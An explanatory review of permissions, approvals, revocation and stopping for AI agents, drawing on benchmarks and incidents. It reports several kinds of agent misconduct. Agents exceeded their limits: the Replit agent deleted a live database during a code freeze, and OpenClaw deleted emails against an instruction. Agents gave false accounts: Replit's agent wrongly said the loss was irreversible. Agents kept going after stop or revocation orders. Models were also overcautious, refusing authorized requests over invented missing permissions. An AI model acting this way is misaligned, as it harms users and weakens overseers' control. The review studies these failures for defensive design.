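Anthropic also checks each action the subagent takes, and ignores any looser permission mode in the subagent's own configuration. When the subagent finishes, the check covers its work and its report, but can only attach a warning for the main agent because the actions have already happened.

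OpenAI's Model Spec ranks competing instructions in a chain of command. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's rules come first, then the product developer's instructions, then the user's. Text in tool outputs, quotations and attached files has no authority by default, but someone with authority can tell the model to follow it. The chain of command guides the model's behaviour but doesn't itself block anything, and it works only if the model correctly identifies the source of each instruction.

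### Do models respect signals about authority?

*SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) examined four related open-source systems that connect agents to chat channels and tools. None gave the model a stable identifier for the user or a list of what that user was allowed to do. Once a message entered the system, the model couldn't tell the user's instructions from instructions in a document it had read.

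The researchers then tested whether models do better with this information. Their benchmark has 135 pairs of scenarios set in a fictional consulting firm. In one pair, the user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, and one of them is to email a client's contact list to someone. A label from the software shows that the memo came from a verified colleague in one scenario and from an unverified outsider in the other. The agent should send the list only in the first case. In other pairs, the scenarios differ in which actions the session permits.

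A model passes a pair only if it gets both halves right, so a model that always acts or always refuses scores zero. The table shows averages for ten models.

| What the model or software had | Unauthorized requests refused | Authorized requests completed | Pairs passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about authority | 40% | 61% | 5.8% |
| Source labels and a list of permitted actions | 86% | 63% | 49% |
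| The same, with every unauthorized call blocked | 100% | 63% | 63% |

The information more than doubled the share of unauthorized requests that models refused, but barely changed how many authorized requests they completed. Perfect blocking didn't help them complete more authorized requests either, because software can't carry out a call that the model never makes. A model can therefore fail to do what a person has authorized even when no rule or check blocks it.

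Siu and colleagues reviewed 500 failures on authorized requests. In 22%, the model refused because the material was sensitive, such as personnel data, without mentioning permission. In 12%, it claimed that some authorization was missing when the software hadn't reported this. The test caused some failures, since 15% of the failures with full information came from runs that hit a five-turn limit.

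The models made different kinds of errors. With full information, GPT-5.4 and three others refused at least 98% of unauthorized requests but completed only 33% to 61% of authorized ones. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorized requests but refused 32% of unauthorized ones. All ten models date from May 2026 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

When a document contained a fake source label or permission, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs, though six of the ten models never did.

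The memo example also depends on a policy choice. Under OpenAI's chain of command, a user who asks an agent to complete a memo's action items gives the memo some authority. The benchmark treats that authority as valid only if a verified colleague wrote the memo. This is sensible when the user may not know who wrote it, but a user who had read the outsider's memo and agreed with it might want the agent to go ahead.

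### What agency law adds

The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is an influential summary of US law on what one person may do on another's behalf. Under section 2.02, an agent has actual authority to do what the principal's words or conduct call for or imply, and whatever is necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives. This authority depends on how the agent reasonably understands the principal's wishes when deciding how to act.

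An assistant that knows the user means only local branches has no authority to delete branches on the server, even if the request was worded more broadly. If the assistant doesn't know what the user meant, its authority depends on how a reasonable person in its position would read the request. An assistant can therefore have authority to do something the user didn't want.

The law is more permissive than Anthropic's rule that anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorized. Under the law, an agent asked to fix tests would be authorized to run them, because that is incidental to the job. It would probably not be authorized to search for someone else's access token, since few people would think a request to finish a task implied that permission.

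Under the *Restatement*, an agent needs the principal's authority to appoint a subagent and remains responsible for what the subagent does. An agent who wrongs a third party is liable to that person even when acting on the principal's orders. The user's approval may settle matters between the user and the assistant, but it doesn't waive the colleague's rights.

The legal scholar Noam Kolt applies this body of law to AI in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). Kolt finds it useful for describing the problems that arise when an agent knows more than its principal, has wide discretion or may not be loyal. But Kolt argues that the usual remedies of incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work on systems that operate at great speed and scale and make decisions people can't interpret.

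More fundamentally, the analogy fails because an AI agent isn't an agent in the legal sense. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. An AI agent that oversteps can't be sued or dismissed as a human assistant can, and any liability falls on the people and companies behind it.

The legal test in Section 2.02 also depends on what one agent reasonably understood. In Claude Code, the agent may have good reason to think a branch is merged because it has read the list of branches. The checking model hasn't seen that list and may have equally good reason to refuse the deletion. Section 2.02 helps to decide whether the deletion was authorized, but not which model should prevail.

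### Should an informed user be able to override any check?

The case for letting users override an automated check is that they often have information it lacks, such as which job is theirs or which files are worthless. They are also usually the ones who asked for the work and will bear the loss if it goes wrong. People may also switch off a check that nobody can overrule. OpenAI says people do this when approval requests are frequent.

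One argument against letting a person's approval prevail is that many approvals aren't informed. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, and even careful reviewers can miss a harmful step that looks routine. Another is that some losses fall on people who never had a say, like the car-rental customers affected by the PocketOS deletion.

The tester study is strong evidence against letting a click on a routine prompt overrule a check. It is much weaker evidence against letting people override a block after reading the reason for it, because nobody had told the testers that a check objected, and they didn't have to name what they were approving. Anthropic hasn't reported the figure that would matter most here, how often people wrongly lift a block by typing a specific instruction.

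Until someone measures that, it seems reasonable to let users override a block when the loss would be their own and they have named the exact action and target. For a colleague's branch or a customer's data, the user's approval shouldn't be enough, even if it is well informed. A checking model often can't tell whose property is at stake, so whoever controls the property should set the firmest limits. Examples include branch protection on a server and Railway's 48-hour delay before it permanently deletes a volume. Both still work when the user and the check have made the same mistake.

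## How long does an approval last, and what does it cover?

Suppose an agent finds ten old files in a folder and asks for permission to delete everything in it. The user reads the ten names and clicks yes, but the agent finishes other work first and runs the command twenty minutes later. By then another program has saved two more files there, so the command deletes twelve. Nobody agreed to delete the two new files, even though the user hasn't changed their mind and no check has malfunctioned.

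### The gap between checking and acting

A fact can change between the time an agent checks it and the time the agent relies on it. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and it is much older than AI agents. Agents run into it because they may do a lot of work between the two steps. *Agents as Software* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a user's calendar early in a conversation and creates a meeting later. The agent should check the calendar again before creating the meeting.

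Waiting for a person to approve an action allows more time for circumstances to change. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (2026) uses the term "stale approval" for a human decision that was correct when the agent asked for it but had become invalid by the time it arrived. This can happen even if the action itself stays the same. For example, if a team has $500 left and a user is considering a $400 purchase, another agent can spend $200 while the prompt is open, leaving too little for the purchase.

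*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) examined 17 security advisories about products that did something lasting outside what a person or policy had approved. In five, the approval still applied after something it depended on had changed, such as a script or a configuration entry. If a user approves running a cleanup script and someone then edits it, the command looks the same but does something else. In the other twelve, nothing had changed, but the product did more than the approval named, displayed or recorded. The sample contains only flaws that vendors had fixed, so it can't show how common either problem is in ordinary use.

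According to the same paper, developers' toolkits handle approvals differently. LangChain's approval component matches approvals to waiting calls by their position in the list, and OpenHands runs every waiting action once the user confirms. Neither rechecks the approval policy or the state of the outside world when the tool runs. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties the decision to one call and its arguments, so it should detect a change to a file's name but not to its contents.

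*Runtime Control for AI Agents* (Bhadane and Yerramsetti, 2026) tests a system that rechecks approvals just before acting. In a scripted replay of 42 cases, later events invalidated 15 approvals. The system held back 14 of the affected actions and compensated for the other, which had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked approvals, so it was bound to miss all 15. The test shows that rechecking can work as intended, but it comes from a vendor and doesn't measure how often real approvals become invalid.

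### One effect, one state, one use

The strict answer is that an approval covers one exact action in one exact situation. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a university lecture, sets out how a developer can implement this:

1. The agent prepares a full description of the action, including its targets and the conditions it expects to hold, without carrying it out.
2. Software computes a digest of the description, which is a short fingerprint that changes if any detail changes.
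3. A person approves that description. The approval works once and, in the lecture's example, expires after 15 minutes.
4. Immediately before the action, software compares the digest again and checks that the conditions still hold. If anything differs, it stops and prepares a new request.

In the folder example, the result depends on what the description includes.

| What the user approved | What happens when the folder holds twelve files |
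|---|---|
| Everything in the folder | The software deletes all twelve |
| Ten files, by name | It deletes those ten, even if someone has rewritten one of them |
| Ten files, by name and content | It deletes the ten if their contents are the same, and leaves the new ones |
| The same ten files, provided the folder holds nothing else | It stops and asks again |

Whether two new files should stop the deletion depends on why the user agreed to it. If the user agreed because the ten files are old downloads, the new files make no difference, and another prompt would waste the user's time. But if the user agreed because the folder looked abandoned, the new files show that something still uses it, and the old ones may not be junk. Bhadane and Yerramsetti tie an approval to the facts that mattered to the decision. Software can't identify those facts unless the request includes them, so an agent that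 infers the folder is abandoned should say so when it asks for approval.

A file can still change in the short time between the final check and the deletion. *From Agent Output to Authorized Transition* (2026) therefore recommends one indivisible step that checks the authority and scope and uses up the approval. In the folder example, software could move the ten files somewhere no other program can write, check them there and then delete them.

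Whether an approval can be reused matters when an agent retries an action. Suppose the agent deletes the ten files but the confirmation gets lost, and another program then saves a new report under one of the old names. If the approval covers only names and can be reused, a retry would delete the new report. A single-use approval prevents this, but the agent then has to find out whether its first attempt worked.

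An expiry time might seem unnecessary when software rechecks everything, but software can recheck only the conditions someone thought to list. Suppose unlisted but relevant changes happen at random, once every four hours on average. The chance that nothing has changed after $t$ hours is

$$e^{-t/4}$$

After 15 minutes, there is a 6% chance that something relevant has changed, and after eight hours the chance is 86%. The right time limit for an approval depends on how quickly things change, so 15 minutes may be too long for a busy shared folder and needlessly short for an archive.

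None of this helps if the agent can act without the approval. *Guarded Commits* (2026) points out that an agent may hold the credential for merging code while a person reviews the changes elsewhere, so the agent can merge them whatever the reviewer decides. In its design, only the component that checks the approval holds the credential. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) adds a later check that compares the changes the user approved with those that occurred. This can reveal a hidden effect, though possibly too late to undo it.

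### What strictness costs

Strict approvals lead to more prompts. If there is a 6% chance of a relevant change, rechecking would add about six repeat requests per hundred approvals. Single-use approvals can add far more, because an agent that runs the same test command forty times would need forty approvals. *Trident* (2026) describes a single-use system that asks again even for an identical call.

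Extra prompts also make people pay less attention to each one, which makes the prompts less useful. In Yan's experiment, requiring approval for every action produced about 65% more prompts than using standing rules.

UT Austin's lecture limits this burden by reserving strict approval for actions with serious consequences. Reading files and making reversible local edits need no approval, and a shared draft only triggers a notification. Sending email or publishing grades requires approval of the exact action, while deleting data requires two people or an emergency procedure. Under this scheme, the forty test runs would need no prompts.

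*Trident* reduces user prompts in another way. If a call falls outside the task's permissions but all its inputs come from trusted sources, the system approves it without showing it to the user, provided the call meets the system's overriding rules. This makes sense as a defence against outsiders who plant instructions in files or web pages. It is less suitable for preventing over-reach, since an agent can misread a trustworthy request.

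### Approving a bounded task

A user can also approve a whole piece of work within limits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares 15 production systems and reports that most ask for approval of single commands or calls. Some offer wider approvals. Devin, a coding agent, asks the user to approve its plan and later the finished changes. The command-line version of GitHub's Copilot lets users grant a permission for an entire session.

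Limits need to describe the task as well as where the agent can work. *Let the Agent Do It?* describes a practitioner who gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its technical permissions allowed.

For the folder, a user could approve deleting up to fifteen temporary files last changed before today, with permission ending when the task does. The two new files would be kept because they don't meet the condition, and the agent wouldn't need to ask again. A good rule can therefore handle changes that would invalidate a fixed list. But it can also let the agent delete an important old file that the user forgot about and might have noticed in a list of names.

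Withdrawing a permission may leave the agent with the same access if another permission also grants it. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a prototype in which a user can write "grant access to calendar for July", review the rule that a model generates from this, and then add the rule. Overlapping permissions can coexist in the prototype, and the user is responsible for managing them.

Limits on quantity are harder to enforce when several agents share the work. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item. It delegates the purchase to two other agents, each allowed to buy one, and together they buy two without either exceeding its own limit. To prevent this, an agent must reserve part of the shared limit before it acts. If a purchase times out, the system should keep the reservation until it confirms whether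 the purchase went through. Ordinary software can mark a retry with the same identifier as the original request, but an agent may respond to a timeout by choosing another shop or splitting the order, which makes the repeat harder to recognize.

### Asking in stages

Users can't set sensible limits until someone knows what the task involves. Zhou and Zhang suggest staged authorization, in which the user first permits limited exploration. The agent then looks for a plan $\pi$ that would do the job well enough and needs only permissions it already has:

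$$\pi \in \Pi_q(g) \quad \text{such that} \quad A(\pi) \subseteq G$$

Here $\Pi_q(g)$ is the set of plans that achieve goal $g$ to quality $q$, $A(\pi)$ is the set of permissions a plan needs, and $G$ is the set the user has granted. The agent asks for more permissions only if it finds no plan in $\Pi_q(g)$ that it can carry out with those in $G$. For example, an agent preparing a report might be able to analyse the records on the user's machine or send them to an outside service. If both would produce a good report, it should analyse them locally instead of asking to share them.

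For the branch request, the user would permit the agent to list branches and read their history, but not to delete any. After looking, the agent would request permission to delete four named branches. Zhu and Wang follow the same pattern, with one certificate for finding duplicate records and another for deleting one. If the agent switches to a different record after the system assesses the deletion, the check fails.

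The exploration stage also needs firm limits, such as no access to files that hold credentials. The PocketOS agent found the access token it used in a file unrelated to its task. Approving a task in stages adds at least one prompt if the task needs more than exploration, but that prompt can list the exact targets.

### Reusing an approval within limits

*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra and colleagues, 2026) presents Conleash, a system that reuses an approval until the agent crosses a boundary the user has chosen. It works with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for linking agents to outside services. Many products let a user allow such a tool once or always, and "always" can cover far more than the user had in mind. For example, someone who always allows a file search so that the agent can find pricing data may also have allowed searches of their entire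 home folder.

When the agent in this example asks to search, Conleash offers narrower choices, such as the current file or the sales folder. If the user picks the sales folder, later searches there run without a prompt, but a search of the home folder triggers a new one. Conleash describes each call by where its data comes from, where that data goes, whether that data is sensitive, and what the call does, such as reading or deleting. An earlier approval covers a new call only if the call stays within the approval's limits on all four. Permission to read files in the sales folder therefore covers reading another file there, but not deleting that file or emailing it to a customer.

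A user can also set rules that no approval overrides, such as never sending outsiders a file that isn't in the project folder. The system tracks sensitive data through intermediate steps, so compressing a file before emailing it doesn't get around the rule.

On 984 recorded sequences of tool calls, Conleash allowed 98.3% of harmless calls without asking and caught 99.4% of calls that went beyond what the user had approved. In 50 real sessions, it detected 278 of 291 boundary crossings. Those crossings made up about a fifth of the 1,435 calls, or nearly six per session, so users would still see a fair number of prompts. An ordinary logic program makes the final comparison, but a language model helps classify the calls, and a classification mistake can put a call inside the wrong boundary.

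In a study with 16 people, participants chose "always allow" 3.5 times as often in Conleash, where it was bounded, as in the comparison system, where it was unlimited. Fifteen preferred Conleash. The narrower options seem to make people more comfortable granting lasting permission. This helps if the boundaries are right, but it also leaves more permissions in force.

In the folder example, bounded reuse, unlike strict approval, would cover the two new files if the user permits deletions anywhere in that folder. Conleash would let the agent delete them because its description of a call doesn't include when a file appeared or who made it. This is fine for a folder of temporary output but risky for one that colleagues share.

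A refusal also needs a scope. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests from Codex, after which it stopped asking and continued with a different method. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new method respected the refusals. Someone who won't let an agent read a password file may object to opening that file, or to any action that needs the password. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users say which they mean.

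### Predicting the next answer

Some systems try to learn how a user would answer a permission request. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people recruited online to imagine training a futuristic personal assistant and to decide which personal data it could share in situations in areas such as health, finance and entertainment.

The researchers then gave a language model examples of a person's earlier choices and used it to predict further decisions. A second method drew on the choices of people with similar preferences. Together they predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Accuracy was 66.9% without history from the person, and history from only one to four requests improved it by 10.8%.

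Accuracy rose to 94.4% when the system made predictions only when its confidence was high. It seems to have done so in about 74.1% of cases. If so, its predictions for the rest would have been right only about 58% of the time, so those are the cases to refer to the user. Wu and colleagues say a complete system should do this and also let people correct predictions and revoke permissions.

These results are encouraging for routine data sharing, but the participants had no real data at stake. Their preferences were consistent within the study, but the study can't show whether they would hold months later. It also didn't cover actions such as deleting files or spending money. Participants often granted too much or too little permission, and a system that predicted their answers perfectly would repeat those mistakes.

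*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) compared six designs for permission assistants in three scenarios. One design turns a single decision into a broader rule. Yan, describing that test, notes that a rule that suits one case may not fit a later one. For instance, a user who lets an agent delete ten log files on an ordinary day might want to keep every log on the day after an outage, but a rule that allows deleting logs would still let the agent delete them.

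Brigham and colleagues found that none of the designs they compared did best everywhere. User input could greatly improve privacy and security, and AI help could make decisions less tiring. The users were simulated, so the results depend on how well the simulations reflect real people, including their fatigue.

### Preferences that shift between tasks

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a coding agent that adjusts how often it checks in. The paper's survey of 21 programmers found that people want different amounts of control over different files and tasks, and that the amount they want changes as they gain or lose trust. Eleven preferred check-ins at important milestones.

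Hedwig keeps firm prohibitions separate from learned preferences. It scores each proposed action not covered by a prohibition, using features such as the size of the change and the user's past approvals and refusals. In the demonstration, it ran actions scoring above 0.90 without comment, ran those between 0.20 and 0.90 but flagged them for the user to inspect later, and asked first only when the score was below 0.20. Later inspection may be enough for a code edit, but it wouldn't protect against a permanent deletion, and Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether an action is reversible.

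A user can withdraw trust for one topic, such as changes to a public programming interface, without losing everything else the system has learned. This is sensible, because trusting an agent's tests is little reason to let it redesign an interface.

The evidence that Hedwig learns from approval histories is weak. Shukla and colleagues used invented histories and ran each condition once, on two small tasks. With a cautious user's history, Hedwig asked about all four changes that a judging model marked as needing approval, plus two that didn't need it. Claude Code, with the same preferences in a written file, asked about two of the four. With a permissive user's history, Hedwig still asked four unnecessary questions. Under the paper's own definition, the published weights also imply that the cautious user's history made Hedwig more likely to approve risky types of change, so either the paper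 describes the weights wrongly or Hedwig learned incorrectly.

Hedwig also infers that a user who has approved at least 90% of requests wants fewer check-ins. Claude Code users approve more than 90% of permission prompts, so nearly everyone might qualify, whether or not they read what they approve. Hedwig records how carefully users review changes, which could help it tell attentive users from careless ones, but the 90% rule doesn't use that information.

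### Why a predicted yes is not a yes

An approval is evidence that the user wanted the action, but its strength depends on how carefully they decided. With $r$ and $f$ again as the shares of unwanted and wanted actions that a person stops, an approval multiplies the odds that the action was wanted by

$$\frac{1-f}{1-r}$$

Suppose a system is 90% sure that the user wants an action, and the user mistakenly blocks 2% of the actions they want. If the user blocks 90% of unwanted actions, their approval raises the system's confidence to 98.9%. If they block only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it rises to 91.1%. Asking again adds little if the user is approving out of habit, because the same habit produces each answer.

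The answers may also come from one unusual period. A user with a deadline in three hours may approve everything, and a system that learns from those approvals could apply the same standard for months. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 30.8% of practitioners said they were more careful at work than on personal projects, so forty approvals on a weekend project are poor evidence of what a user would allow on a company's live database. Keeping a separate history for each project would help with this. Giving recent decisions more weight would help a system detect when a user's standards change, but neither method would show whether the user had read the prompts.

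A user who is asked to approve an action can notice a forgotten file, ask a question or impose a condition. A system that acts on a prediction of the user's answer removes that opportunity, even if the prediction is accurate. If it stops asking about deletions, for example, it also gets no new answers that could show its predictions about them are wrong. Occasionally asking about actions it expects the user to approve would show whether the user's preferences have changed.

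A user can choose to rely on an agent's predictions by telling it to handle routine file sharing as they usually would. That is a real approval, but it covers only the kind of decision the user had in mind. Within those limits, a good prediction may be enough for actions that are easy to reverse. For the ten files, the agent would do better to use its prediction to prepare the request for approval, listing the files the user probably wants to delete and pointing out the two that have just appeared.

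## What should happen when the user changes their mind?

An approval can stop matching the user's wishes even if the facts behind it stay the same. Suppose a user approves inviting 40 customers to a product demonstration. After the agent has sent 20 of the invitations, the user writes, "Leave Dana out." Cancelling the whole batch would be wrong because the user still wants the other invitations to go out. The agent may also have already sent Dana's invitation.

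### What each kind of change affects

A user can add a requirement, correct one, withdraw one or stop the work. Withdrawing a restriction ("forget the price limit") expands what the agent may do, while withdrawing part of the task ("leave Dana out") reduces it. The table gives a sensible default for each case.

| Change | Permissions already given | Actions under way | Work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
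| Add: "attach the agenda" | Stay, but may not cover the new step | Pause those that need the addition | Keep it, and add what is missing if possible |
| Correct: "Thursday, not Tuesday" | Lapse if they relied on the old detail | Stop those that use it | Redo what depends on it |
| Drop a restriction: "the room can cost more" | Stay, and widen only as far as the user said | Continue | Keep it |
| Withdraw part of the task: "leave Dana out" | End for that part | Cancel that part | Report it and offer to undo it |
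| Stop | End for the whole task | Stop in a safe state | Leave it in place and report it |

Under these defaults, the agent leaves finished work alone after a withdrawal or a stop until the user decides what to do with it, because undoing it is another action that can go wrong. If the user has edited a document that the agent drafted, deleting the draft would also delete the user's edits. Not all tests check whether agents handle this well. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and software tools, simulated users who change their goal are told to ask for any clean-up themselves.

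After a correction, the agent also has to work out which earlier results are still valid. *Commitment Hierarchies under Intent Revision* (2026) reports that current agents either start again or carry on with a request the user has abandoned. It proposes that agents decide separately whether to keep, patch or discard each result. On one benchmark, redoing results that were still valid after a typical change made up 43% of the work of starting again. If the date of the demonstration changes, for example, the agent has to edit the unsent invitations but doesn't need to look up the customers again.

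Permissions need the same selective treatment. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Closure Graph*, describe a system that records which permissions and facts each proposed action depends on. In their example, a user approves flights for two passengers and then moves passenger B to another date. B's old flight loses its permission because it depended on the old date, while passenger A's booking is unaffected. For a value $v$ with a limit, such as B's fare, the system calculates

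$$\text{auth}(v) = \text{avail}(v) \cdot b(v) \cdot \prod_{u} \text{auth}(u)$$

Every term is 1 or 0. $\text{avail}(v)$ is 1 if the system worked out the fare from current facts, and $b(v)$ is 1 if the fare is within the user's limit. The product is 1 only if every permission that the fare relies on still holds. When the date changes, $\text{avail}(v)$ drops to 0 until the system looks up a new fare. If the new fare is $120 and the limit is $100, $b(v)$ is 0, so the system asks the user to raise B's limit and doesn't ask about A again.

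In tests with three models on airline and retail tasks, this system made actions safer than existing checks did while keeping task completion high. But developers had to write out the dependencies for each kind of task beforehand, which is much easier for flight bookings than for a request to tidy up a project.

### Half the invitations have gone out

Wang and colleagues also let a user approve a group of actions that share some details. In the invitation example, all 40 emails have the same date and text, but each has its own recipient. If the user says "Leave Dana out," only Dana's email is affected. If it is among the 20 unsent emails, the other 19 need no new approval. A new date would affect all 20 unsent emails and make the 20 sent ones wrong. The agent would have to ask before sending corrections, because the user approved only one email to each customer.

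What the agent can do about Dana depends on how far that email has got:

- If it is still in the agent's own list, the software can remove it.
- If the mail service has accepted it for later delivery, the agent has to ask the service to cancel it and then check that it did.
- If it has reached Dana, nobody can take back what it says, as Zhou and Zhang point out about any information already delivered. The agent should say so and offer to send a follow-up, but it shouldn't send one without asking.

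Sometimes the agent can't tell which of these is true. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) presents a system for ending an agent's authority that can report "indeterminate" as well as success or failure, and never treats a timeout as success. Similarly, an agent that doesn't know whether Dana's invitation went out should tell the user so.

The agent also needs to react quickly. If it sends an email every three seconds and takes 30 seconds to read the user's message and react, another ten will go out first. If Dana's email is equally likely to be anywhere among the 20 unsent ones, there is a 50% chance that it is one of those ten. Software can avoid this by pausing the batch as soon as the user's message arrives. But if the agent started one script that sends all 40 emails, pausing the agent won't pause the script, so the script needs its own way to stop.

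The user's reason can also apply to other recipients. Dana may be on holiday, or the invitation may contain something that Dana's employer shouldn't see. If three other recipients work for the same company, the agent could hold their emails and ask the user about them while it sends the rest, since a delay of a few minutes does little harm.

### How well agents follow a change

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested six models on 165 web tasks with the InterruptBench benchmark. The tasks involve online shopping, maps, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's management pages. For each task, a model wrote an initial request that differed from the real one, and a later message that corrected the initial request. The later message arrived after 60% as many actions as the agent had taken when given only the initial request.

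Each message was an addition that supplied a missing detail, a revision that corrected a wrong one, or a retraction that removed an unnecessary restriction. The researchers also tried sending three messages of mixed kinds in a row. The table shows how often agents met the user's final request without and with the update. The single-update rates come from the paper's counts of paired successes and failures.

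| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction | Three mixed updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 13% → 55% | 2% → 54% | 30% → 52% | 5% → 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 13% → 44% | 4% → 41% | 26% → 39% | 4% → 41% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8% → 38% | 5% → 37% | 18% → 38% | 5% → 39% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12% → 30% | 2% → 26% | 16% → 30% | 5% → 21% |
| Qwen3 | 8% → 27% | 1% → 26% | 20% → 28% | 4% → 24% |
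| Mistral Large 3 | 8% → 22% | 2% → 18% | 13% → 19% | 3% → 14% |

(The paper's appendix defines the outcome labels for revisions and retractions the wrong way round. Read literally, it would mean that updates made results much worse, which contradicts the paper's own success curves.)

Those curves show the share of tasks completed within a given number of actions after the update. They rise quickly for about ten actions and then level off. When the update was an addition, Opus had succeeded on about 50% of tasks after ten actions and 55% after 30.

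Retractions made the least difference because an agent that obeys an unnecessary restriction can still find the right answer. Revisions made the most difference because an agent working from a wrong detail almost never succeeds. In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user changed the starting point. In the failed run, the map's form still contained the old starting point, so the agent reported times for the wrong journey. To succeed, it needed to update the form and recalculate the route as well as acknowledge the message.

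Success generally rose with each extra message. Opus's success rate was 5% with no extra messages, 21% with one, 36% with two and 42% with three. But each message also supplied information the agent needed, so the rise doesn't show that agents cope well with repeated changes. DeepSeek's success rate fell slightly from the second message to the third, and Zou and colleagues suggest that later updates interfered with earlier ones, but the difference was only one task out of 165. Even the highest success rates were low, and it's unclear how much of the failure came from the change and how much from the difficulty of the tasks, because the comparison runs never received the update. All six models date from 2025.

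InterruptBench's main limitation for studying permissions is that its updates only supplied information. No update cancelled a permission or required the agent to undo anything it had done, and even a "retraction" let the agent do more than before. An agent could therefore do very well on the benchmark and still send Dana's invitation.

### When a change takes permission away

Newer experiments cancel permissions. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, the system withdrew an approval just as the agent was about to change a customer's record. The agent still made the change in all twelve runs, which covered four models. The benchmark's standard scoring gave every run full marks because it compares only the final database. When the agents received a notice of the withdrawal, none of them made the change.

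A larger test mixed withdrawn approvals with other changes, such as a new version of the record. Without a notice, GPT-5.6 Sol completed an unauthorized change in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. Agents had no way of seeing a silent withdrawal, so these results reveal little about their willingness to obey one. With a notice, the counts fell to 1 and 0, so strong models seem to respect a withdrawal that reaches them in time. The much smaller Qwen2.5-7B still made unauthorized changes in 15 of the runs meant to include a notice, but in 12 of those 15 it had sent the change before the notice could arrive.

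Telling agents that the user has changed their mind is more reliable than giving them a way to check. With a status tool available, GPT-5.6 Sol checked after the change in 34 of 36 runs and made 2 unauthorized changes, while Sonnet checked in 12 runs and made 22 unauthorized changes. In a coding experiment, three strong models could check whether they still had permission to publish, but none did so before its first attempt. All 12 runs published without permission when the publishing service didn't check either. A service that did check blocked unauthorized publishing in every run, and in 11 runs the agent instead published to a separately approved test site, as its instructions directed.

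Agents sometimes miss an explicit withdrawal. *HINTBench* (2026), a benchmark of agent failures that involve no attacker, describes a case in which an agent asks whether to cancel a meeting. The user says yes, then adds in the same message that the meeting is with an outside partner, so the agent should not cancel it. The agent cancels it anyway. In *Joi-Bench-Task* (2026), which tests voice agents, GPT Live left out the result of a withdrawn task in only 40% of cases. Hearing an unwanted result is a small nuisance, but the same mistake matters more if the agent is sending email.

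During a long task, an agent may get the same permission from two sources, and it must remember both to know whether it still has permission when one ends. *ResidualAuth* (2026) tests whether a model's summary of past permissions keeps enough detail for it to answer correctly after one is later revoked. Keeping the record in ordinary software is safer because details can't be lost in a summary.

### Two instructions that didn't hold

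Summer Yue directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, she connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to her main email inbox. According to TechBriefly (2026), she told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but "don't action until I tell you to". This had worked for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but on the main one the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of instant messages in which Yue ordered the agent to stop. She wrote that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini.

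The agent most likely lost the instruction through compaction, in which software replaces the older part of an agent's history with a summary when the history grows too long. A large inbox would fill that history much faster than a small test inbox. *Governance Decay* (2026) measured the effect of compaction across seven model families. Agents that reliably refused a forbidden action while the rule was in their history would take that action after a summary left the rule out.

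Compaction wouldn't explain why the agent ignored the later messages. They may have waited in a queue until the agent finished its current work, or the model may have processed them and continued anyway. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026), a catalogue of design decisions in the software around agents, recommends reloading standing rules from their original source after every summary and keeping the user's messages word for word, up to a size limit. That would help preserve an instruction, but the agent could still fail to follow it. If the software had given the agent permission only to read email until Yue approved the list, the agent couldn't have deleted anything, even with a bad summary or a model that didn't follow instructions.

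In the Replit case, the agent seems to have disregarded an instruction it still had. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning nobody should change anything, and The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) reports that he had told the agent not to change code without permission. The agent deleted the live database anyway. According to Dhaka Stream, the database held data on 1,206 executives and 1,196 companies.

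SFist (2025) quotes the agent as later admitting that it had "panicked" and disregarded an instruction to show all proposed changes first. The admission is poor evidence of why the agent acted, but it suggests that the agent still had the instruction. The freeze also seems to have been only an instruction, since the agent could still change the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible and acknowledged a problem with changes during a freeze.

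The agent then told Lemkin that nobody could reverse the deletion. But Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes, according to The Stack, and Masad said the company had backups. After an unwanted action, a user should check the service's own records and recovery options before relying on what the agent says.

### Asking an agent to stop and making it stop

A stop sent as a message works only if the model receives it, recognizes it as an instruction and stops instead of finishing the task. Software can enforce the stop regardless of how the model responds, by blocking the model's next tool call.

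In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) ordered GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to halt partway through a harmless server check. The order arrived either as a message in the conversation or in the output of a command. Neither model stopped in any of the 40 trials, and they ran about 2.5 more commands on average. When the order came as a message, all 20 final reports mentioned it, so the models had detected it but continued anyway. When it came in command output, none of the final reports mentioned it.

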